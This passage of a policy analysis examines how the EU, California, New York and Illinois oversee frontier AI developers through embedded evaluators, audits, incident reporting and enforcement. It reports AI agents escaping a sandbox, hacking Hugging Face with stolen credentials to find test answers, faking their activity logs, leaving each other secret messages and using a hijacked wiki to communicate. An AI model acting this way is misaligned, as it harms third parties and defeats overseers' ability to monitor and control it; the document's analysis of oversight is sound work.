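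Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the idea to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. Gyges is right about the legal position, since Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, while a bank cannot remove its supervisors. But METR can still publish, and a company that removed its evaluators after a critical report would have to explain why. That gives METR some influence, though probably less when the company's release schedule is at stake.

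OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. On 12 September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (which studies the behaviour of AI systems) and Goodfire (which studies the inner workings of models). Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

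The pilots are short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and manipulation. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The staff will examine whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can elicit them, whether they occur when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind them.

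NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but he welcomes the pilot because it is voluntary and he thinks well of the assessors. On 4 December, less than three weeks after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the work, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it.

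The public might not have learned this under a stricter contract. At Apollo's insistence, OpenAI had agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency". An evaluator without that right might have to publish "we found no evidence of subversion" and let readers assume that it had been free to investigate.

Both companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors *or* evaluators. A company could therefore keep the pledge by hiring a firm to check its procedures, without letting any outsider test a model. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its pilot as fulfilling the accord without mentioning Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

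In the EU, embedded evaluation might become a legal duty without any new legislation. The European Commission announced on 27 November that the AI Office would hold an online workshop in January 2027 on the state of the art in conducting it. The Office wants proposals on several open questions:

- whether evaluators should see internal-only models, training data, records of in-house use and advance notice of new training methods
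- how to give evaluators credit for earlier work that they did under confidentiality agreements
- on what grounds, and for how long, a developer may delay publication
- whether a report should say that a redaction affects its conclusions
- whether individual evaluators should rotate, or wait before taking a job with the developer

The Office may leave these questions open, but the Code requires developers to use state-of-the-art methods. If the Office comes to regard embedding as the state of the art for some risks, such as loss of control, a signatory that tests only finished models will find it harder to defend its assessment.

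### Compulsory audits and voluntary ones

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require much less of developers than the Code does. A large developer has to disclose the extent to which it used third parties, but it probably doesn't have to use any.

On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois was the third state to pass this kind of law for frontier developers and the first to require annual independent audits. New York had dropped a similar requirement from the RAISE Act. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that technology companies lobbied fiercely against the Illinois law, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not.

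Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois act closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California and New York. It therefore covers the same large developers and also leaves out models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits start on 1 January 2028. The Illinois Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

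The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, sets out how an audit works. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with specialists in the safety of frontier models. It may read the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on company premises and can restrict note-taking.

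The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Officials may ask to see the report itself, which the developer may also redact.

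Such an audit would have helped with the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. Unlike the Midas Project, an auditor could have read the internal records of which safeguards were in place and how OpenAI had decided that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The auditor would also have had to interpret the disputed wording of the framework, because the report must describe any deviation from it. California officials would have had a written finding from someone who had seen the evidence, perhaps months before they opened their own investigation.

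A developer that promised one attempt per network, and kept that promise, would pass the audit every year. The auditor may recommend ways to improve the developer's processes for complying with the act, but has no duty to say that the test was too weak.

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set rules for people who audit or assess AI. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor or assessor. Outside testing is currently voluntary for companies, as CIO Dive notes in its report on the signing.

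AB 1405 requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A check on whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would seem to qualify, but an external evaluator who only measured a model's hacking ability probably would not have to register.

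A registered auditor may not audit its own work or assign to the audit anyone who worked on the same subject for the company in the preceding 12 months. Its staff may not negotiate a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature removed that rule. Staff can therefore still seek a job with the company once the audit ends, which gives those who hope to do so a reason to be lenient.

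The audit report must state what the auditor did not assess and where it lacked evidence or access. This rule is useful and resembles the right that Apollo negotiated with OpenAI. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish it.

SB 813 requires the same agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing a model's risks and choosing suitable ways to measure them. Applicants must propose their own benchmarks and methods, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), and the agency can suspend or end a designation for conflicts of interest, poor records or false statements. Designated organisations must report each year on their methods and funding.

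SB 813 as enacted is much weaker than its earlier versions. Under one draft, courts hearing injury lawsuits would have presumed that certified developers had taken reasonable care. The final law makes an audit relevant in such a case but not conclusive, so a developer has less to gain from hiring one of these organisations. The June 2026 version, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysed, would have set up a commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards. The final law has no such commission, so the agency must judge each applicant's methods without a state standard to compare them with.

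For now, only Illinois's law requires audits, and it lets developers choose the auditor. California will vet auditors, but hiring one is voluntary. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told CIO Dive that she saw the two laws as a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI called them a step in the right direction but would prefer a federal requirement.

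The recommendations that California's Government Operations Agency issued on 18 November would change this. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require them to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. In an emergency, the state could order a dangerous model shut down immediately, and companies would need verified procedures for carrying out the order. Governor Newsom also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Four outside experts advised on the report. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that safety advocates support the plan and that Newsom called on Congress to treat it as a minimum.

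These recommendations would take effect only if the legislature enacted them. California would then combine compulsory testing like the EU's with a power to act on the results. The state would also need far more expertise than SB 53 requires. Someone would have to write the baseline standards and keep them current, and an official deciding on a shutdown might have only hours to judge whether an evaluator's alarming result was sound.

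| Measure | What outsiders do | Compulsory? | Main date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Test models with systemic risk | Yes for signatories, with two exemptions | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Whatever the developer chooses; the developer discloses how far they took part | No | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same as under SB 53 | No | In effect from January 2027 |
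| Illinois SB 315 | Audit compliance with the act every year | Yes for large frontier developers | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Assess risk, with a state designation | No | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Audit compliance with state law | Registration yes, audits no | Register due by 1 January 2029 |
| California recommendations | Test models from training to deployment | Yes, if enacted | None yet |

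Other governments are considering similar schemes. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act". Under the draft, the federal government would license verification organisations, and large developers would have to hire them for audits. Virginia has ordered its officials to study whether such organisations would be feasible.

### Who pays the evaluators

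Under all these schemes, the developer pays for its own inspection, which creates a conflict of interest. Illinois and California both forbid fees that depend on the result, so a developer cannot pay more for a favorable report. But an auditor who wants to be hired again still has an incentive to write one.

A developer can benefit from its choice of evaluator even when everyone involved is honest. Suppose three qualified evaluators each have an independent 30% chance of overlooking a dangerous ability. A developer that picks one at random has a 30% chance of a clean report. If it consults all three and shows only the most favourable report, the chance rises to about 66% (1 − 0.7³). The Code of Practice should prevent this in the EU, because a Model Report must include all results relevant to the risks. The state laws give less protection, since a developer publishes only summaries.

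A regulator could avoid most of the problem by collecting the fee and assigning the evaluator itself. None of the measures in the table does this, although New York already charges large developers for the costs of DIGIT, so it has a way to collect the fee.

Evaluators can also depend on developers socially as well as financially. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. AB 1405 bars auditors with any "other interest or relationship" that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, which might cover a close friendship. But the field is small, and a rule that excluded everyone who had lived, studied or worked with a developer's staff would exclude many of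 the people who know how to test a model. METR judged Anthropic's evidence about misalignment harshly, which suggests that such ties do not always lead to a favourable report.

### Too few evaluators

The AI Office selected 20 experienced organisations to advise it on external evaluators. More such organisations may well exist, but the same few names recur in the companies' announcements. METR is embedded at Anthropic and is one of OpenAI's four assessors. Gyges considers METR too thinly staffed to check even one company, and six people cannot follow everything that a developer with thousands of employees does. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too few resources or companies ignore their findings.

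The shortage is probably worse for testing than for auditing. Under the Illinois Senate's text, an auditor can hire the technical specialists it lacks on contract. AB 1405 accepts licensed accountants who follow their profession's independence rules. Large accounting firms could therefore enter the market quickly. They are good at checking records against written promises, but they would struggle to find out whether a model can do more than the developer's tests show. If "independently audited" comes to cover both kinds of work, a company could satisfy its customers with the cheaper records check.

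The state proposals would add to the demand for evaluators. SB 53 covers a handful of companies, but California's November recommendations would apply baseline standards and independent testing to all AI companies. Unless the legislature limits the testing to the riskiest models, the few capable evaluators would have to divide their time among many ordinary ones.

### What redactions hide

Evaluators often see more than they are allowed to publish. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence on the speed of Anthropic's research. It had a plausible reason, but readers have to take METR's conclusion largely on trust.

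An evaluator can make up for part of the loss by commenting on the redactions. Anthropic published a legislative proposal in June 2026 that included this, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A developer would have to give an independent evaluator its unredacted risk report and access to its most capable models. The evaluator would publish a review stating whether the redactions were appropriate, whether they mattered and whether it disagreed with the company's rating of each risk. Except for confidential details, the developer generally could not restrict what the evaluator published, including complaints about the developer's conduct.

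Such a review would have told readers of Anthropic's August report that the withheld examples made the monitoring look worse, but readers would have had to rely on the evaluator to judge how much worse. Secrecy therefore makes it more important that someone has checked the evaluator's competence.

### Who checks the evaluators

The AI Office has started work on such a check. At an online workshop with experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026, it presented a proposal for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. On 21 October, the European Commission published a report on the workshop along with *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which says that evaluators should know the subject of the risk, have the skills to test for it and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

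The participants broadly liked the proposal but raised questions and concerns, and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office calls the report its current view, which may change as the field develops. It had chosen the participants for their record in evaluating models, so many of them are likely to be among the organisations it would later score. This overlap was hard to avoid with so few experts, but it gives the participants an interest in criteria that suit established evaluators.

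A score could greatly affect whether a signatory can claim the Code's exemption for finding no suitable evaluator. If the Office published a list of high-scoring organisations, a signatory could hardly claim the exemption while any of them were available. But a very demanding score could make the exemption easier to claim, since a developer could point out that almost no organisation reaches it.

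Points for degrees, experience and ownership are fairly easy to award, but they are weaker evidence of whether an evaluator is good at elicitation, which is what a regulator most needs to know. California's register has the same limitation. An auditor registers by supplying its contact details, any certifications it holds, a short description of its services and an account of its procedures. Nobody tests the auditor, and the agency's website must state that registration is not an endorsement. Even this kind of register is expensive. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

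Good credentials on all sides would not settle a disagreement about results either. On the practice networks, the external evaluator got 58%, and the company might produce another registered evaluator who got 44%. An official would then have to decide whether the first used unrealistic tools or the second gave up too early. The Commission can appoint its own independent experts to test the model, but it has to choose them well and understand their reports.

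A regulator that relies on outside evaluators still needs far fewer specialists than one that tests every model itself. Those specialists could also measure the evaluators' skill directly by training a model to have a dangerous-looking but harmless ability, hiding it behind refusals, and asking each evaluator to find it. Building such a model takes expertise, but the regulator could use the same one to test every organisation on the list, provided none of them told the others what to look for.

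## Incident reports and whistleblowers

A regulator can learn that a model is dangerous without testing it or hiring anyone who can. If a model breaks into another company's servers, for example, the break-in is evidence of what the model can do. All three laws require developers to report certain incidents, and the regulator may also hear from an employee who speaks up. Several incidents in 2026 showed how much reporting depends on the law's definition of an incident.

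### What developers must report

Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures, under the wording of Article 55 that act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes. DLA Piper (2025) sets out the Act's definition of a serious incident, which is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

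- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act defines many of these terms vaguely or not at all. The Code of Practice is more precise about timing. According to the law firm BCLP, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. They have 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the Code (2025).

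California and New York use an identical definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four types:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

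California's definition was once wider. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists a late change that limited certain types of incident to those that actually cause harm. The San Francisco Public Press reported that legislators had weakened the duty to report hacking. Under the current law, a developer whose model weights were stolen would not have to report the theft to the state unless someone was hurt, however capable the model. A signatory of the EU's Code would probably have five days to report the same theft.

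| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models with systemic risk | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| To whom | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for signatories | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred |
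| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline in the Act's general duty | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
| Contents | For signatories: timeline, harm, chain of events, the model's part, root cause, corrective steps | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short statement, whether in-house use was involved | Same as California |
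| What others see | What the Commission or the developer discloses | Anonymised yearly report to the governor and legislature, from January 2027 | Anonymised yearly report to the governor and legislative leaders, from January 2028 |

Both states exempt the reports themselves from their public records laws. They also let members of the public report incidents, but the state offices don't have to review those reports.

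### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach

The first big test of these rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and was running the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was a service that fetched software packages. KQED reports that the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. About 700 agents, each a running copy of a model, took part in the attack, according to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research that Mission Local describes.

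*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares these events with the state definition. The first three types of incident are easy to rule out. The types that concern stolen weights and loss of control require an injury, and none is known to have occurred. This excludes the events even though OpenAI had plainly lost control of its models in the ordinary sense. The damage also fell far short of the scale that defines a catastrophic risk.

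The fourth type, deception, is a much closer call because the breach had to meet all three of its conditions. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's report in late August found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which is strong evidence of deception.

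The second condition is that the deception happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exclusion is narrower than KQED suggested when it wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI was testing the models' ability to hack and, as far as is known, had not designed the test to make them deceive OpenAI. The breach therefore arguably meets this condition too.

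The remaining condition is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider it the hardest to satisfy, since an attack with no injuries and limited financial damage falls far short of mass casualties. One could reasonably argue that the condition was met, because SB 53 lists an unsupervised cyberattack and escape from the developer's control among the routes to catastrophe, and the models had done both. But someone would still have to judge whether the breach made a disaster on that scale materially more likely.

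Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He spoke before METR published its evidence about the faked logs, which was the best evidence of deception, so the state's public answer did not take it into account. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

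Arnold and Llerena object that the definition requires a developer to know that an incident shows increased risk before it has to report it, even though officials need the report to find out whether the risk has increased. They would require a short report for any unexpected event that reveals advanced abilities in a dangerous field or a failure of safety measures, and keep the narrow definition for more burdensome disclosures.

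Senator Wiener told Mission Local he believed that SB 1047, his earlier bill, which was vetoed, would have covered the breach, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He also said the people who had dismissed his warnings as science fiction were wrong. He had been more positive about SB 53 shortly after the breach, telling KQED that it was "meaningful and impactful" but that the work was not finished. He was running for Congress at the time and had an obvious interest in claiming vindication, but OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now wants a stronger law too.

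### The same facts in New York and the EU

New York's definition would give the same result because the New York State Senate's text uses the same wording. DIGIT could probably use its rulemaking power to ask developers about escapes that injure nobody, but it could not rewrite the definition as easily.

The breach was more likely to count as a reportable incident in the EU. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable, and says that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office. The breach fits well into the Code's category of cybersecurity breaches, which have a five-day reporting deadline. Under the Act's own definition, the argument would probably depend on whether the damage to Hugging Face's systems was serious harm to property.

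The larger difficulty is that Article 55 applies to models on the market, and OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before release, though not testing in real-world conditions. According to MLex (2026), it is unclear how these rules apply when a model escapes a test that was supposed to be contained. The Commission could argue that an attack on a real company's servers took place in the real world, whatever the developer had intended, and the developer could answer that it never chose to test anything there. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), an article on the AI Office's inquiries to OpenAI and Anthropic, reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach.

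If all three laws covered such a breach, and the developer learned of it on 16 July, the day Hugging Face made it public, a report would be due by 19 July in New York, 21 July under the EU's Code and 31 July in California. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so California officials could have learned of the breach from the news ten days before the report was due.

### The other incidents of 2026

Other incidents that summer fit the definitions even less well. In the spring, OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, producing about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, after outside researchers found the posts. It also filed a report with the Commission, which refused to say when the report had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.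 Reuters had found that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks before saying anything publicly, so the date would help show whether the company reported "without undue delay".

OpenAI may not have had to file its serious incident report. Hennis (2026) makes this case in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a post on a training firm's website. Nobody died, infrastructure kept running, and Hennis finds it hard to call chatter on an abandoned wiki serious property damage. Hennis thinks the Code made filing easier because it states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

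OpenAI did not file a formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems after a service that distributes software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The article also notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it. OpenAI thus reported one incident that probably fell below the legal threshold but did not formally report RubyGems, which suggests that developers have considerable discretion over what they report.

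Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed the first three of the four cases in which its models broke into real systems during hacking evaluations. These would be weaker cases than Hugging Face under the state laws, because the models were already online by mistake and did not need to deceive anyone to get out. SB 53 also requires incident reports only for frontier models and encourages them for others. If a Claude model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations caused a death, Anthropic would not have to report it under SB 53.

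The EU's Code partly covers events that cause no harm. It tells signatories to consider "near misses", a term that Hennis says does not appear in the Act. A near miss can be grounds for updating a Model Report, which developers send to the AI Office. The Office could therefore learn about an escape that hurt nobody, but later than through an incident report, and only if the developer decided that the event affected its risk assessment.

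### Who can speak up

An employee can tell a regulator what the company has left out of its reports. SB 53 protects a "covered employee", meaning one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, who reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal channel and update them monthly on what the company has done about their report.

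Late amendments to SB 53 removed its protection for contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that the changes narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The criticism is fair, but California's general labour law softens the effect because it already protects employees in any job who disclose what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. SB 53 adds protection for disclosing a danger that breaks no law, but only for covered employees.

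OpenAI noticed irregular activity by its agents as early as May. If an engineer who maintained the company's servers had reported it to the Attorney General in June, the engineer probably would not have counted as a covered employee. The general whistleblower law would have helped only if the engineer reasonably believed that OpenAI was breaking a law, and the state's view is that SB 53 did not require a report even after the attack. A member of the safety team would have been in a better position, but would still have needed reason to believe that the agents posed a catastrophic risk.

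New York's rewritten act has no whistleblower section. An employee can use the same reporting channel as any member of the public, but must rely on the state's other laws for protection against dismissal. The AI Act relies on the EU's general whistleblower directive, which protects contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff. The AI Office also runs a channel for anonymous tips. The EU's written protections are the widest of the three, but most of the developers' engineers work in the United States, where an EU directive would probably do little for a dismissed employee.

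### Judging reports and noticing silence

Regulators can receive incident reports without testing models themselves, but someone still has to separate the serious reports from the trivial ones. Ziosi lists how to triage incident information among the choices California still has to make. A "short and plain statement" that a model left its sandbox could describe a harmless software fault or the start of something like the Hugging Face attack. To tell which, an official would want to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what the model had been told to do, which safeguards were off and how long the developer took to regain control. Arnold and Llerena list questions of this kind, and an official needs some knowledge of evaluations to ask them and understand the answers. A wider definition of an incident would catch more of the ones that matter, but it would also bring in many more reports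 to sort.

Even an honest developer can file an inaccurate report. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had altered their own logs, and a company that relied on those logs would have passed the errors on to the state. METR and Redwood found the alterations, but only because OpenAI gave them access. They had also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the incident. California's law gives the Office of Emergency Services no investigators of its own for such work.

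States could at least share the incident reports they receive. New York's act lets DIGIT pass such reports to other government bodies, and *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel. An office with few specialists could then learn from how another office interprets the same report.

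Unreported incidents are harder to deal with, because authorities that receive no report cannot tell whether nothing has happened, the developer has noticed nothing or the developer has decided that it need not report. Hugging Face detected the July attack days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Outsiders found the wiki, even though the Code of Practice lists public forums among the places developers may monitor for signs of trouble. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that analysed SB 53, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

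## What each regulator may demand, order and fine

The three laws give regulators very different powers over a developer they suspect of withholding information or testing badly. The European Commission can demand documents, test the model itself, have it withdrawn from the market and fine the company. California and New York rely mainly on their attorneys general, who can sue for a limited sum. Neither state's frontier AI law gives officials access to a model.

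### Dialogue first, then documents

The AI Office normally starts with informal talks called technical compliance dialogues, which it began holding in the year before it had enforcement powers. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, these dialogues remain its "first tool of choice", and it may use its formal powers if they are not sufficient. The Act sets no fine for a vague answer in these dialogues.

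Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can formally request the documents that the Act requires a developer to draw up, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must include its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the possible fines. The Commission can fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply, even if the developer's lawyers wrote it.

Suppose the company with the fifty practice networks has reported its score of 28%. The Commission could use an Article 91 request to obtain the test logs, which would show that the testers made only one attempt per network. The logs would not show what score ten attempts would have produced, so someone would have to run the model to find out.

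### When the Commission may test a model

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds. The first is to check whether a developer is complying with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel. This second ground covers only models with systemic risk, but the Office can use it without first requesting documents or waiting for an alert. In both cases the Office must consult the AI Board but does not need its consent.

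The Commission appoints the scientific panel's 60 independent experts, most of them academics, for renewable two-year terms. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must describe the facts, give reasons and name a contact at the company. The Commission can then decide whether to use its powers.

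*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members to issue an alert, or 31 if all 60 seats are filled. A request that the Commission obtain information from a developer needs the support of a third of the members, and the AI Office decides whether to grant it. Only the members working on the task, normally a rapporteur and two contributors, may see what the developer sends, so most of the panel might have to vote on an alert without reading the confidential evidence for it.

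The European Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss models that had escaped control, whether people can still monitor new models, and AI that improves itself. No qualified alert has become public.

### How much access the Commission can demand

Article 92 mentions access through an API, the interface that ordinary software uses to query a model, and through other technical means, including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the details. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under it, the Commission can ask for the model's weights, access to the machines that host the model, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with the model. The Commission can demand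 every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The access must be appropriate to the evaluation's purpose, so a developer could object to handing over weights if a few hundred ordinary queries would settle the question.

The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the time limit. It may also set minimum speeds, which can determine whether a test is practical. Ten one-hour attempts at each of the fifty practice networks take 500 hours, or about three weeks, if the developer allows only one session at a time, but ten hours if it allows fifty at once. The regulation also forbids technical or other constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", so a developer presumably cannot offer only a version that refuses every hacking task.

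The Commission can also require the developer to disable logging of the testers' activity, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A developer that could read the test questions might train its next model on them or adjust its filters to match. But companies also use such logs to detect intruders, and a tester with the weights of a frontier model would be an attractive target for thieves. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must assess whether the expert has suitable security protocols.

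The Commission's powers under Articles 90 to 93 are broad over the model but narrower over the company that develops it. They don't let the Commission search a developer's offices or compel its staff to answer questions in person. An embedded evaluator, like the one METR has placed at Anthropic, can ask an engineer why a monitor was off in a particular week, whereas the Commission would have to send the question to the company in writing.

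### Who carries out the tests

The AI Office can run the evaluation itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can choose them through a public call, which it may use to build a standing list. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or hire experts under the EU's general financial rules.

To judge whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with developers, and any earlier work for the Commission. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any developer, including the one under investigation, over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation does not say that such a contract disqualifies the expert.

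Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, sits on the scientific panel, and Apollo has an agreement to assess OpenAI's work. The Commission would have to weigh that agreement before asking him to test a model from OpenAI or one of its competitors.

A developer can object to an expert in writing. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the criteria. This demanding standard should make it hard for a developer to delay a test by contesting one expert after another.

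### Orders to change or withdraw a model

Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" measures from a developer. Since it can fine a developer that does not comply, these requests are orders in all but name. The Article lists three types:

- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright policy and the appointment of a representative in the EU
- measures to reduce risk, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level
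- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model

The first item omits Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate models using state-of-the-art methods. Read literally, the text lets the Commission order a developer to correct its copyright policy but not to repeat a poor hacking test. The Commission could still fine the developer for the poor test, or evaluate the model itself and then order safeguards.

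The only condition on the third item is that the measure be necessary and appropriate. As written, the Commission therefore needs less evidence to recall a model than to order a better filter. Relying on this would be unwise, because EU measures must be proportionate and a court would probably want solid evidence for a recall.

Many cases may end before the Commission orders anything. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue, in which the developer can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. Settling this way saves time, but the AI Office still has to judge whether the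 promised safeguards would work.

The July regulation lets the Commission act faster when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission can then order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding, a provisional conclusion that the developer has infringed the Act.

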